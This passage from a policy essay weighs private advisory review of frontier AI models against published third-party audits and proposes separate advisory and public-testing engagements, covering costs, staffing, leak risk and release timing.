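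Private advice does get flaws fixed, as OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent showed. If publicity discouraged such exchanges, users would be less safe even though more information would be public.

How serious this is depends on how much less developers show reviewers when the findings will be public, and how much more pressure they feel to make repairs. Nobody seems to have measured either effect. Suppose 100 models have one serious flaw each. In private reviews, developers show the reviewers everything, the reviewers find 40 of the flaws, and developers repair 30. If the findings are public and the reviewers still find at least 30 flaws, and developers repair them all, users are no worse off and outsiders are better informed. If the reviewers find only 20, 10 more flaws reach the public than under private review, even if developers repair all 20.

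A reviewer who wants access to the next model feels pressure to stay on good terms with the company, even when giving advice in private. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with companies so that the companies will want to work with them again, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

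The best answer to the objection is two separate engagements. During training, an adviser works privately with the engineers, with wide access and no duty to publish. Later, a different team tests the release version against criteria fixed in advance and publishes its conclusion whatever it is. The split also keeps advisers from judging their own work, which is why product certifiers may not advise their clients. American bank supervisors already keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, while the Federal Reserve publishes its stress test results. But unlike a bank, which can't refuse its examiners, an AI developer could cancel the second engagement.

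The developer should commit publicly to the public review before the private one begins. Otherwise it could use the private review as a rehearsal and invite the public team only for models that did well. It should also agree not to mention the private advice in advertising, since outsiders can't check it.

The two teams need some contact, because if the developer ignores a serious flaw that the adviser found, the second team may miss it and publish a reassuring report. The developer could give the second team a list of the serious flaws, without the adviser's opinions or name, so that the team can test each repair. Some advisers would write more cautiously if they knew about the list, but much less so than if they expected their whole report to be published.

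A second engagement at AAL-1 would add perhaps $300,000 to $600,000, which the developer of a frontier model can afford. Staffing and security are bigger problems. Skilled people are hard to find, and each team that examines a launch is unavailable for other work. Every extra person with access to an unreleased model also increases the risk of a leak. Working on site under the controls described above reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

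The delay is harder to accept. Three weeks of private advice followed by three weeks of public testing would take six weeks, more than the 30 days the executive order allows the government. The second team can prepare its tests while the adviser is working, but it needs the final version before it can reach a conclusion. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, a sensible compromise is to launch on time, state clearly that the public review is unfinished, and publish the result when it is ready. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so the developer should wait for the public review to finish before releasing one.

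Private advice alone is enough when an update is minor and the developer makes no public claim about the review. A second engagement is justified when a new model is among the most capable in existence, or when the developer wants customers to rely on what the reviewers found.
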